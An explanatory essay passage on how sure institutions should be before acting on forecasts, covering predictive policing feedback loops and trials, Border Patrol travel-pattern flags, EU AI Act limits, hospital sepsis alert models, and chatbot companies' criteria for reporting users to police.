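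If both districts have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random level, and the odds of each level depend only on the balls the urn started with. If it started with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely, so the police could end up permanently convinced that A has 90% of the crime. If the rates differ at all, one district eventually gets all the patrols. In the paper's example, the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, and eventually visits only B.

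However, this can take a very long time. If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour, and we ignore chance, B's share of the patrols would take about 37 years of daily visits to rise from 50% to 60%. Real systems can move faster because they discard old records. When Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol, they trained it on only the previous 180 days of records.

The table shows a simple version in which police make 1,000 patrols each round and divide them according only to the crimes found in the previous round.

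| Round | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Crimes found in A | Crimes found in B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 |
| 10 | 298 | 702 | 30 | 77 |
| 20 | 141 | 859 | 14 | 95 |
| 30 | 59 | 941 | 6 | 103 |

The split in round 2 matches the true crime rates, since B has 52.4% of the crime. The police then overshoot because they treat B's 58 crimes as new evidence about B, when some were recorded only because of the extra patrols.

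#### A correction

Ensign and colleagues propose keeping each crime record with a probability equal to the share of patrols that went to the other district. In round 20, each of A's 14 crimes has an 86% chance of staying in the data, and each of B's 95 crimes has a 14% chance. About 12 crimes remain for A and 13 for B, so one corrected round undoes 19 rounds of drift and returns the next round's patrols to 476 in A and 524 in B.

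The method discards about three quarters of the records in that round. Police could instead keep them all and divide the crimes in each district by the number of patrols there, which gives 10% and 11%. Survey statisticians have used this kind of weighting since the 1950s. Ensign and colleagues also ran 300 simulations, each covering a year, in which they filtered the data going into PredPol's algorithm without altering the algorithm. The patrols varied widely around the correct split.

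The correction depends on officers finding crime at its true rate wherever they go. If officers in one district search twice as many people per hour, they will find more drugs per patrol there, and the correction will not remove that bias. The correction also requires some patrols in every district, because weighting cannot recover information from a place nobody visited.

#### Which records the loop affects most

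The feedback loop is strongest for offences that police discover themselves, such as drug possession, carrying weapons and many traffic offences. It is much weaker for burglary and car theft, which victims usually report because their insurers require it. Assault probably falls in between, since people who distrust the police may not report it.

In Ensign and colleagues' Oakland data, one area had 609 recorded drug incidents and another had 7, but the estimated number of daily drug-use incidents was only about 1.6 times as high in the first. For the two areas with the most records, the urn model assigned all patrols to one of them when it used only crimes that officers discovered, although the correct share was 56.7%. If crimes reported by residents get half the weight, the paper's formula gives about 60%.

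In the model, using reported crime removes most of the error. But the model assumes that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate, so Ensign and colleagues suspect that the result would be worse in practice.

Patrols can also reduce recorded crime, because a parked police car may deter a burglar. A police force that retrained its model on those records could withdraw patrols from the places where they worked best, much as an aid agency could stop sending cash because earlier payments had prevented hunger.

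### What the field trials found

The most favourable evidence for PredPol comes from *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015), which describes trials with police in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. In three Los Angeles divisions, officers were randomly assigned each day to patrol squares chosen either by the software or by a crime analyst, without knowing which. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's catalogue of crime programmes, reports 7.4% less crime for every 1,000 minutes of patrol under the software than under the analysts' maps. At average patrol levels, the reduction was 4.3 crimes a week, according to the Inter-American Development Bank's *Hot Spot Police Patrolling with Predictive Models vs. Crime Analysts*.

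The trial counted burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, so patrols detecting more crime should not have distorted the result much. But the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* points out that several of the researchers had a financial stake in PredPol.

The same review describes how Atlanta's police tried PredPol in two zones in 2013. Crime fell by 8% and 9% there while rising in zones without the software, and the department extended PredPol to the whole city. This is weaker evidence, because the zones weren't chosen at random and crime in a small area goes up and down for many reasons.

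In a randomised trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, researchers from RAND, a policy research organisation, compared districts that used a forecasting model with similar districts that did not. Over seven months in 2012, they found no meaningful drop in property crime. The districts using the model differed in how fully they carried out the plan, so the trial is stronger evidence about how one police department used the forecasts than about the forecasts themselves.

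In Philadelphia, Jerry Ratcliffe and colleagues randomly assigned 20 police districts to different responses to forecasts from another program, HunchLab. Where marked cars patrolled the forecast squares, property crime was 31% lower than expected, but the result was not statistically significant. Unmarked cars had no clear effect. *Was the pope to blame*, a 2020 paper by Taylor, Ratcliffe and Fisher, describes the experiment as working "practically, but not statistically", because even in a big city, very few crimes happen in such small squares within a few hours.

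If the squares would have had 40 crimes without extra patrols and had 28 with them, the difference of 12 would be only about one and a half times the difference that chance typically produces between two such counts. A trial would therefore often miss a real 30% reduction, and Philadelphia's result is compatible with either a large benefit or none.

#### Predictions that nobody acted on

In 2023, Aaron Sankin and Surya Mattu published an analysis of 23,631 predictions that PredPol made for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. Fewer than 100, or under 0.5%, matched a crime of the predicted type that was reported later. A police captain told Sankin and Mattu that the department had hardly used the software, if at all, so deterrence cannot explain the low success rate. Plainfield was therefore an accidental hold-out, a set of cases in which the system makes forecasts but nobody acts on them.

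The fair comparison for a 0.5% success rate is with squares chosen at random. A town of Plainfield's size contains about 670 squares, so if there were one relevant crime per shift, the chance of it happening in a random square would be about 0.15%. The software might then have done better than chance while still sending officers to about 200 quiet squares for each crime. That could be acceptable if the officers had nothing more useful to do, but such a prediction gives them no reason to suspect anyone they meet there.

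#### The developers' reply on bias

PredPol's developers used data from the Los Angeles trial to respond to the charge of bias. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) compared arrests on days when the software chose the squares to patrol with arrests on days when analysts did. Each racial or ethnic group's share of arrests did not differ significantly between the two. The software's squares had more arrests but also more crime, and the number of arrests relative to crime was no higher.

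This is good evidence that the software did not make arrests in Los Angeles more biased than they already were. But as The Markup (2021) notes, the developers claimed only that it did no worse than the analysts. Both relied on police records, so any bias in those records could have affected both groups of arrests equally. The trial also lasted only months, a short time for a feedback loop to build up.

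Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in April 2020, citing the cost during the pandemic. Kent had dropped it two years earlier. The company renamed itself Geolitica and closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which makes the ShotSpotter gunshot detectors, hired Geolitica's engineers. It had already bought HunchLab, so the technology behind the two best-known systems for predicting where crime will happen ended up with the same firm.

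### Chicago's list of people at risk

Chicago's Strategic Subject List was meant to identify people who would be involved in shootings. In late 2013, a police officer unexpectedly visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old on the list, and warned him not to commit further crimes. McDaniel had no record of violence, according to Oakland North.

Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood evaluated the first version of Chicago's Strategic Subject List, which named 426 people, in *Predictions put into practice* (2016). People on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed than similar people who were not on it, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The list may have identified some people who went on to shoot someone, but police investigating shootings could also have started with the names on it, in which case the arrests would partly reflect where police looked.

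Only three of the city's 405 murder victims over about a year were on the list. Those three were 0.7% of the people listed, a murder rate roughly 50 times that of Chicago as a whole, so the forecast was informative. Yet more than 99% of the murder victims were not on the list, and more than 99% of the people on it were not killed. An informative forecast can have such high error rates because murder is rare even among people at high risk.

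These numbers could justify offering someone a job or help with moving house, which would do some good even for people who were never in danger, but they are a poor basis for a threatening visit. In *Heat Listed* (2021), McDaniel told the journalist Matt Stroud that he was shot twice because his neighbours had seen the police at his home and taken him for an informer. If he is right, the forecast helped cause the event it predicted.

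Later versions of the list gave scores to about 400,000 people. Chicago's police stopped using it in November 2019. Two months later, the city's inspector general criticised it for counting arrests that had not led to a conviction, so a mistaken arrest could raise a person's score.

### Drivers flagged by the US Border Patrol

The Border Patrol's programme predicts what is currently in a car. Cameras photograph number plates, and an algorithm flags vehicles by where they came from, where they went and which route they took. Driving on back roads, renting a car or making a short trip to the border can be enough to attract attention. *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025) describes how agents then pass tips to local police, who look for a traffic offence that lets them stop the car. Officers call these "whisper stops" because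 the driver doesn't learn the real reason.

In 2022, sheriff's deputies in Texas stopped Alek Schott. He had driven from Houston to a town near the border, stayed overnight and gone to a business meeting with a colleague. The deputies held him for more than an hour, searched his car and found nothing. The deputy who stopped him said, "nine times out of 10, this is what happens".

Accounts of how well the flags work differ widely. One former agent told Tau and Burke that once he learned which patterns to look for, 85% of his searches found contraband. A former official from another area knew of no successful seizure based on travel patterns alone.

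The base rate is a reason to doubt that any automatic flag could reach the higher figure of 85%. Suppose one car in 10,000 carries drugs, and an algorithm flags 90% of those cars but only 1% of the others. Among a million cars, it would flag 90 with drugs and 9,999 without, so fewer than one flagged car in a hundred would contain drugs. To reach 85%, agents would have to be very good at picking out the cars with drugs from that group.

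The agency could easily measure its false alarms, since each search shows whether the suspicion was right. But local police sometimes disguise the tip in their reports, so outsiders can't count the false alarms. To find out how many smugglers the algorithm fails to flag, the agency would have to compare these searches with searches of cars chosen at random, which US law generally doesn't allow away from the border and its checkpoints.

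The programme has since grown to include financial records. In September 2026, 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* revealed that the Border Patrol has Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams. Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data to Decide Who Gets* describes how an analyst noticed financial activity that he associated with drug trafficking and sent a tip about Kyle Olson to the Montana Highway Patrol. An officer stopped Olson in May, citing an obstructed number plate, and police found marijuana. They charged him with driving under the influence and possession with intent to distribute.

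This tip led to drugs, but one success is weak evidence that such tips are reliable unless we know how many stops found nothing. According to The New Republic's *Secret DHS Unit Pulling People Over Based on Their Financial Data*, the marijuana came from Olson's job at a licensed cannabis farm in California. Customs and Border Protection, the parent agency, says it follows the law and privacy rules but will not disclose its data or methods.

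### British plans and the European ban

The UK government wants a live map of England and Wales that predicts where knife crime will happen and detects early signs of antisocial behaviour. It set aside £4 million for prototypes by April 2026 and aims to have the full system working by 2030, according to National Technology News' *UK government to use AI to predict crime before it happens*. The map would combine data from police, councils and social services, including information on the behaviour of known offenders. A street could therefore become a hotspot because of who lives there, which makes the map less purely a forecast of places than PredPol was.

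Ministers are also considering forecasts about individuals. The Spectator Australia's *The police won't be allowed to use AI to solve crimes* (2026) cites a report that police would use predictive analytics to identify the 1,000 men who pose the greatest danger to women and girls. Such a list could draw on past violence, which is much better evidence than where someone has driven. As in Chicago, whether the list protects anyone will depend on what the police do with the names. A new national centre for police AI will receive £115 million over three years to test and spread such tools, according to RUSI's *Police Reform at a Glance*.

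Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that assess the risk of a person committing a criminal offence "based solely on" profiling or an assessment of personality traits. Profiling here means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, for example by their movements or finances. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the principle is that the authorities should judge people by what they have done, not by what software predicts they will do.

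The ban leaves much predictive policing legal. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists forecasts about places, companies and administrative offences among the uses the ban does not cover. Police may also use AI to support a human assessment that rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity. The law firm Freshfields says a place forecast can still fall under the ban if police use the location data to profile a person. The Act does not apply to systems used only for national security.

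The scope of the ban therefore depends on the word "solely". Under the European Commission's guidelines, any other element in the assessment must be real, substantial and meaningful, so a police force could not escape the ban by adding a token fact to a score. A force would probably break the ban if it stopped drivers only because software found their travel patterns suspicious, but probably not if it also had a witness's description of the car.

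Systems that assess a person's risk of offending but fall outside the ban count as high-risk and will have to meet other requirements, including human oversight. The EU changed the timetable in July 2026, and most of those requirements now start on 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

The delay matters because errors in such systems can affect many people. Dutch probation officers used a program called OxRec about 44,000 times a year to assess the risk of reoffending. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that an investigation found its assessments were wrong in a quarter of cases, and that the justice ministry ordered the probation service to adjust the program or stop using it.

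### How far a patrol, a stop or an arrest can be undone

The required certainty should rise with the harm that a mistake does to an innocent person.

| Action | What an innocent person may lose | What police can put right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patrol | Usually nothing directly | They can leave and patrol elsewhere |
| Stop and search | An hour or more, and privacy | They can let the driver go, but cannot undo the search |
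| Arrest | Freedom, money, a vehicle or a job | They can release the person and return property, often after long delays |

A patrol is the easiest of these actions to reverse, so police can reasonably send one on weak evidence. A patrol becomes more harmful if officers treat everyone in a forecast square as a suspect. Any minor offences they find also stay in the records after the patrol ends, though the correction for patrol numbers can limit their effect on later forecasts.

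A stop needs much better evidence. Suppose the public thinks catching one drug smuggler is worth searching 50 drivers. Under the cost-loss rule, the threshold for a stop is then a 1/50, or 2%, chance of finding drugs. In the example with a million cars, a flagged car had only a 0.9% chance of containing drugs, so police should not have stopped it on the flag alone, even though the algorithm flagged only 1% of innocent drivers.

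An arrest can do far more harm. In February 2025, police in Kingsville, Texas, stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo at the Border Patrol's request and gave speeding as the reason. They found no contraband but arrested him on suspicion of money laundering because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash, which his employer said came from customers. Prosecutors brought no charges and eventually gave up trying to keep the money and the truck. By then, the employer had spent an estimated $20,000 on legal fees, Tau and Burke report. Some people never recover property that police seize, according to the ACLU of Maine.

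Release doesn't undo the other consequences either. Gizmodo describes a Florida man who spent 83 days in jail after a false facial-recognition match. He lost his job and his car, and his family became homeless. That software identified a suspect for a past crime, but a mistaken arrest based on a forecast could do the same damage.

Police bear little of this harm. A fruitless search takes an hour of an officer's time, while the driver loses that hour, some privacy and sometimes much more. An agency that considers only its own losses will set the threshold far too low and stop too many people. Lawsuits can make police pay for some of the harm, but slowly. In June 2023, Schott sued over his 2022 stop, and the Institute for Justice, which represents him, still listed the case as active in 2026.

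## Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It accounts for about 1.7 million adult hospital stays a year in the United States, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026). Many hospitals run software that monitors patients' records and alerts staff when sepsis seems likely. The harms and benefits of acting on an alert fall mostly on the same patient, which makes it easier to say how sure a doctor should be before acting. When police stop a car because of a forecast, by contrast, the driver bears the burden and other people benefit.

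### Why doctors treat before they are sure

In the same paper, each hour of delay in treating sepsis is associated with a 4% rise in deaths. At that rate, a three-hour delay would raise a patient's risk of dying from 10% to about 11.2%. The true effect is uncertain because the patients whom doctors treat quickly differ from those they treat slowly.

Confirming sepsis usually takes much longer than three hours. No single test detects it, and a laboratory often needs a day or more to grow bacteria from a blood sample. Doctors therefore start antibiotics when they suspect sepsis.

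Suppose that waiting three hours for a clearer picture adds 1.2 percentage points to a septic patient's risk of death, and that an unnecessary course of antibiotics does as much harm as adding 0.1 points. Patients with sepsis will get the antibiotics either way, so treating now is better if

p × 1.2 > (1 − p) × 0.1,

which means a probability of sepsis above about 8%. For a patient in shock with a 40% risk of dying, the same delay adds about 5 points, and the threshold falls to 2%.

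The 0.1 is invented, and doctors disagree about the real figure. International guidelines from 2021 recommend antibiotics within an hour if sepsis is probable, but allow up to three hours of investigation if it is only possible and the patient is not in shock. *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups* (2025) takes "probable" to mean at least a 50% chance. A doctor who waits three hours whenever the chance is below 50% implicitly treats an unnecessary course of antibiotics as at least as harmful as a three-hour delay for someone with sepsis.

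### What the software reads and what staff do

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, makes one of the most widely used sepsis alert systems. The second version of its model uses a patient's age, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, nursing assessments, medication and procedures to calculate a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. An alert appears when the score passes the hospital's threshold. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 731 hospitals were using this version by August 2025, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first.

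Other systems differ in how much evidence they require. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that TREWS, a system developed at Johns Hopkins University, waited for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting staff at one hospital because clinicians there had requested it. This reduced false alarms but gave staff less lead time. COMPOSER, a system at the University of California San Diego, labels a case "indeterminate" if the patient's data look too unlike its training data. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) report in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* that this cuts false alarms by 75%.

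An alert from any of these systems is a request for someone to look at the patient. COMPOSER's alert goes to an emergency nurse, who can answer that treatment is already in progress, that no infection is suspected, or that they will notify a doctor immediately. If the doctor also suspects sepsis, the usual next steps are blood cultures, a test for lactate (which builds up when organs are failing), antibiotics and sometimes fluids.

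### Forecasting sepsis or copying the doctor

Epic's first model reached hundreds of hospitals before outsiders had tested it thoroughly. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), also led by Andrew Wong, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model's AUROC was 0.63, which means that it would give a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it 63% of the time. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUROC of 1.

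The model missed 67% of sepsis cases, although it flagged 18% of all patients. About one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. Doctors had already given most of these septic patients timely antibiotics, so the model flagged only 183 whose treatment was late, or about one for every 38 patients flagged.

Epic had reported better results. A researcher quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it used billing codes to determine the timing of sepsis. The Michigan team considered this method too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients.

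In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) found a more basic problem. They tested the first model three times on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, each time counting fewer of its predictions. In the last test, they excluded every prediction made after staff had ordered a blood culture, a lactate test, antibiotics or fluids, because such an order suggests that someone already suspected sepsis.

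| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before staff acted on a suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, 5% of the flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 4.9% of all patients, so the alert barely helped identify who had it.

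The likely reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. When a doctor suspected sepsis and prescribed antibiotics, the patient's score rose, so the model appeared to have predicted the sepsis. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* quotes Donna Tjandra as saying that testing a model on data from after that point "can make the model's performance appear strong".

A sepsis alert is useful as a forecast only if it comes before staff would have acted anyway. An alert two hours before a patient meets the formal criteria gives no useful lead time if the doctor ordered antibiotics an hour before the alert. In 85% of the sepsis cases in Kamran and colleagues' data, staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria.

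The third test was somewhat biased against the model because it used the highest score from each stay up to the cut-off. Patients who never developed sepsis often had days in which to reach a high score, while half of the septic patients met the criteria within five hours. The performance of a simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. But the performance of Epic's model fell further, which suggests that it did depend on the doctors' suspicions.

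An alert that only repeats a suspicion could still remind a busy team to act on it. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had published evidence of better patient outcomes with the same model (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*). Boussina and colleagues mention a small randomised project at one hospital in which patients treated with the help of Epic's score spent more days alive and out of hospital. Results also vary by hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the first model's AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests.

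#### The second version

These results no longer apply to hospitals that have switched models. Epic's second version does forecast sepsis. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, each of which had adjusted it to its own patients. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, and 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only predictions made before clinicians acted. In the cases it caught, its score typically crossed the threshold 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians acted, depending on the health system.

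The model still produces many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The score needed to catch that share ranged from 14 in one system to 37 in another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few. The model also can't give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count, so some of the patients who become septic fastest get no forecast. The researchers had to leave out 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan for this reason.

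### Whether alerts save lives

An accurate forecast helps only if staff respond and the response works. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) reviewed 11 studies and found that only three had measured what happened when hospitals used the alerts.

TREWS has some of the most encouraging results. In two years at five hospitals, it generated 31,591 alerts. Clinicians evaluated 89% of them and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those. Roy Adams and colleagues (2022) compared septic patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with those whose alert was not confirmed in that time. The first group had 18% lower mortality, and the system helped staff treat cases nearly two hours earlier on average, according to Scientific American.

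Adams and colleagues adjusted for how ill the patients were. But staff may also have responded promptly because the case was clear or the ward had enough nurses that night, and either could improve survival. Since both groups had alerts, the comparison shows that patients did better when someone responded quickly, but not how many would have died in a hospital without TREWS.

Boussina and colleagues studied 6,217 septic patients in two emergency departments before and after the launch of COMPOSER. They report a 17% fall in deaths, but the actual death rate fell by only 8%, from 10.3% to 9.5%. They got 17% by comparing the 9.5% with the 11.4% that their statistical model estimated would have died without the alert. That estimate isn't unreasonable, since the five months with the alert were mostly winter, but more than half of the reported benefit depends on it. The fall was statistically significant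 at one of the two hospitals.

The number of patients labelled with sepsis also rose, from about 7.2 a day before the launch to 7.9 afterward. If the alert led doctors to find more mild cases, the death rate among labelled patients would fall even if the alert saved no lives. But winter infections could also explain the increase, and the patients' median severity did not change, so extra mild cases probably account for only part of the drop in the death rate.

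#### The Saudi trial

The strongest evidence comes from SCREEN, a randomised trial with about 60,000 adults on 45 wards in Saudi Arabia. *Electronic sepsis screening and mortality* reports that the trial ran from October 2019 to July 2021. At first, computers on every ward calculated when to alert staff but did not display the alerts. Every two months, the researchers switched on the alerts in five more wards, in random order, until all 45 had them. The wards still waiting served as controls. Deaths in hospital within 90 days were 15% lower with the alerts, after statistical adjustment.

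This design avoids the main problems of the other two studies. The researchers counted deaths among all patients, so a change in who got a sepsis label couldn't create an apparent benefit, and they didn't group patients by how quickly staff responded. The design's weakness is that the periods with alerts came later on average, and Covid reached the hospitals partway through. The result therefore depends on how well the adjustment accounted for changes over time.

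SCREEN tested an alert based on a simple rule called qSOFA, not an AI model. According to NEJM Clinician, it alerted the nurse and doctor when a patient had at least two of fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion. These are signs that a patient is already ill, so much of the benefit may have come from getting staff to act on what they could have seen for themselves. The trial is good evidence for alerts, but showing that better forecasting saves more lives would require a trial comparing an AI model with a rule like this.

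#### More recent results

A randomised trial at one hospital in Thailand tested a machine-learning alert. According to the 2025 review, about 68% of septic patients in the alert group got antibiotics within an hour of arriving, compared with 60% in the other group. If each hour of delay affects the risk of death as much as the observational studies suggest, treating eight more patients in a hundred sooner would change the death rate very little, and only a very large trial could detect the difference.

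In north-west London, patients flagged by a digital alert had a 14% lower death rate and were 35% more likely to get intravenous antibiotics within an hour, according to ARC Northwest London's *Digital Sepsis Alert*. Faster antibiotics alone can't easily explain a reduction of that size. Alerts may also lead to closer monitoring, or other changes in the hospitals may explain part of the difference.

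### When successful treatment hides the risk

Retraining a hospital's sepsis model on recent records can make it worse at identifying patients who need early treatment, because its earlier alerts changed the outcomes in those records. Suppose 30% of patients with a certain pattern of symptoms die without early treatment, but only 10% die when an alert prompts it. Patients with a milder pattern don't trigger the alert, and 15% of them die. A model retrained on these outcomes would rank the sicker patients as safer and could stop flagging them.

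Matthew Lenert, Michael Matheny and Colin Walsh warned in 2019 that prognostic models would become "victims of their own success" in this way. The hospital might also switch off a good alert because its accuracy had fallen, when the fall was a sign that treatment was working.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, suggest reading results such as the 2021 test of Epic's model with this possibility in mind. It probably doesn't excuse that model, however. Kamran and colleagues note that the 2021 study had left out hospital stays in which staff could have received alerts, yet it found about the same accuracy as their own study, which included them.

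The usual research definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, depends partly on what doctors do, so an alert that changes their decisions can distort the model's measured accuracy. To meet the definition, a patient must have signs of organ dysfunction and a suspected infection, which counts only if staff take a culture and give antibiotics. If an alert leads to treatment that prevents organ damage, the patient never meets the definition and the alert looks like a false alarm. If it leads a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics for someone whose organs are failing for another reason, the patient may meet the definition and the alert looks correct.

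Wong and colleagues looked for such distortion and found that sepsis rates did not change significantly after hospitals introduced Epic's second version. This is reassuring, though the two errors could also have canceled out. All four health systems had already used alerts from the first version, so the comparison doesn't show what the rates would be without alerts.

The definition also places the onset of sepsis later than doctors would want to start treatment. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. A model that accurately predicts this onset three hours ahead would still alert doctors four hours after the average time these clinicians recommended.

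### How a model can stay accurate while harming patients

The opposite problem arises when a hospital uses predictions to decide who should not get treatment, which can make the predictions self-fulfilling. van Amsterdam and colleagues give an example from cancer care. A hospital wants to spare dying patients the side effects of radiotherapy, so it builds a model of six-month survival and treats only those likely to live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds the treatment from the patients it would help most.

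Suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour, and radiotherapy extends life only for those with fast-growing ones.

| | Everyone gets radiotherapy | Only patients predicted to do well get it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow-growing tumours: alive at six months | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Fast-growing tumours: alive at six months | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Total alive | 120 | 90 |
| AUROC of the model | 0.60 | 0.75 |

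Thirty more people die within six months, and the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.75 because the two groups' outcomes now differ more. A hospital that monitored only AUROC would conclude that the model had improved.

A calibration check would detect a change, since the model predicted 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. But a model that improves outcomes also loses its calibration. The paper proves that if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, either nobody's treatment changed or the changes made no difference to the outcome. If the hospital responds by retraining the model, it will predict 20% survival for these patients, and the calibration check will no longer detect the problem.

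The proofs cover a simple case, in which the model sorts patients into two groups and the hospital previously treated everyone alike. In that case, if a sepsis alert directs extra care to high-risk patients and the care works, the alert's accuracy should fall because those patients do better than predicted. Accuracy would also fall if low scores led nurses to check some patients less often and those patients did worse than predicted. A drop in accuracy can therefore mean that the alert is helping patients or harming them, and a hospital can tell which only from their outcomes. Self-fulfilling harm is more likely when a hospital uses a score to ration intensive-care beds or to decide that further treatment is pointless.

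### What a false alarm costs

A false alarm does little immediate harm if the first response is only to check the patient. Wong and colleagues calculate that, with predictions made 12 hours ahead, staff would have to deal with between 21 and 35 alerts from the second version of Epic's model for each case of sepsis. At five minutes each, that is about two to three hours of a nurse's time per case, which seems worthwhile for an earlier start on treatment.

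Giving antibiotics after every alert would be much worse. They can cause allergic reactions and bowel infections, and unnecessary use helps resistant bacteria spread. Doctors can stop the drugs when cultures come back negative, but can't undo the effects of doses already given. Resistance also harms the hospital's future patients, so a doctor who considers only the current patient will treat at too low a probability of sepsis. Checking the patient first is better, even though an alert that is right 13% of the time exceeds the earlier example's 8% threshold for giving antibiotics at once. A five-minute check barely delays treatment and will often show that the patient doesn't need antibiotics.

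Boussina and colleagues studied only patients who turned out to have sepsis, so their results don't show how many patients received antibiotics because of a false alarm. That number would help a hospital choose its alert threshold.

Staff also stop paying attention to alerts. Staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the alerts from Epic's model in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026). In San Diego, where each nurse received fewer than two COMPOSER alerts a month, staff closed only about 6% without acknowledging them. The hospitals differ in other ways, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that the number of alerts matters.

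If staff respond to 13% of alerts regardless of how ill the patient is, a model that flags 60% of sepsis cases gets a response in only 8% of cases. With a stricter threshold, the model might flag only 40% of cases, but it would get a response in 36% if staff responded to 90% of alerts. Raising the threshold can therefore help more patients, even though the model misses more cases. By contrast, the surveys on earthquake alerts gave little sign that false alarms would cause so many people to stop responding, though a phone owner may get fewer alerts in years than a nurse gets in a week.

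Hospitals can also silence repeat alerts for the same patient. Wong and colleagues found that silencing them for eight hours after each alert greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of those that remained were still false.

A more drastic answer to ignored alerts is to let the software call for help itself. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) describes a study by Nahass and colleagues of a system that predicts when any hospital patient is about to deteriorate, from sepsis or another cause. The system automatically activates the rapid response team, staff who treat patients in sudden decline. After the hospital introduced it, the team went out more often and fewer inpatients died, though this kind of study can't prove that the alerts were the reason. Automating this step is easier to justify than automating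 antibiotics, because the team can leave if the patient is well. But the hospital has to make sure that needless calls don't keep the team from patients already in danger.

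## Reporting chatbot users to the police before any attack

Chatbot companies scan conversations for signs that a user may hurt someone, and occasionally report a user to the police before anything has happened. As with a sepsis alert, software flags a case and a person decides what to do. But a nurse can examine the patient, while the company's reviewers see only what the user typed. If they are wrong, the police may visit someone who was only joking or venting.

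### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, an automated system at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, flagged the account of a user in British Columbia for conversations about gun violence. Staff reviewed the account and banned it but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the user, an 18-year-old former pupil of the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed five children and an educator at the school before killing herself. The attack wounded another 27 people, according to the Government of British Columbia (2026).

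OpenAI explained its decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. O'Leary (2026), its vice president of global policy, wrote that from what the company could see in June, it "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which was its threshold for telling the police. According to The Next Web (2026), following a Wall Street Journal report, about a dozen employees reviewed the conversations and some recommended contacting the Canadian police.

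After the ban, the user opened a second ChatGPT account, and OpenAI's system for spotting banned users who return failed to connect it to the first. The company found the second account only after the police had named her.

In the letter, O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had made its referral criteria "more flexible", because "a user may not discuss the target, means, and timing of planned violence" but may still be about to commit it. A referral no longer needs all three to appear in the conversation. If someone planning an attack had an even chance of mentioning each of the three, independently of the others, only one planner in eight would mention them all, while seven in eight would mention at least one. But many more harmless users also mention one of the three than mention them all.

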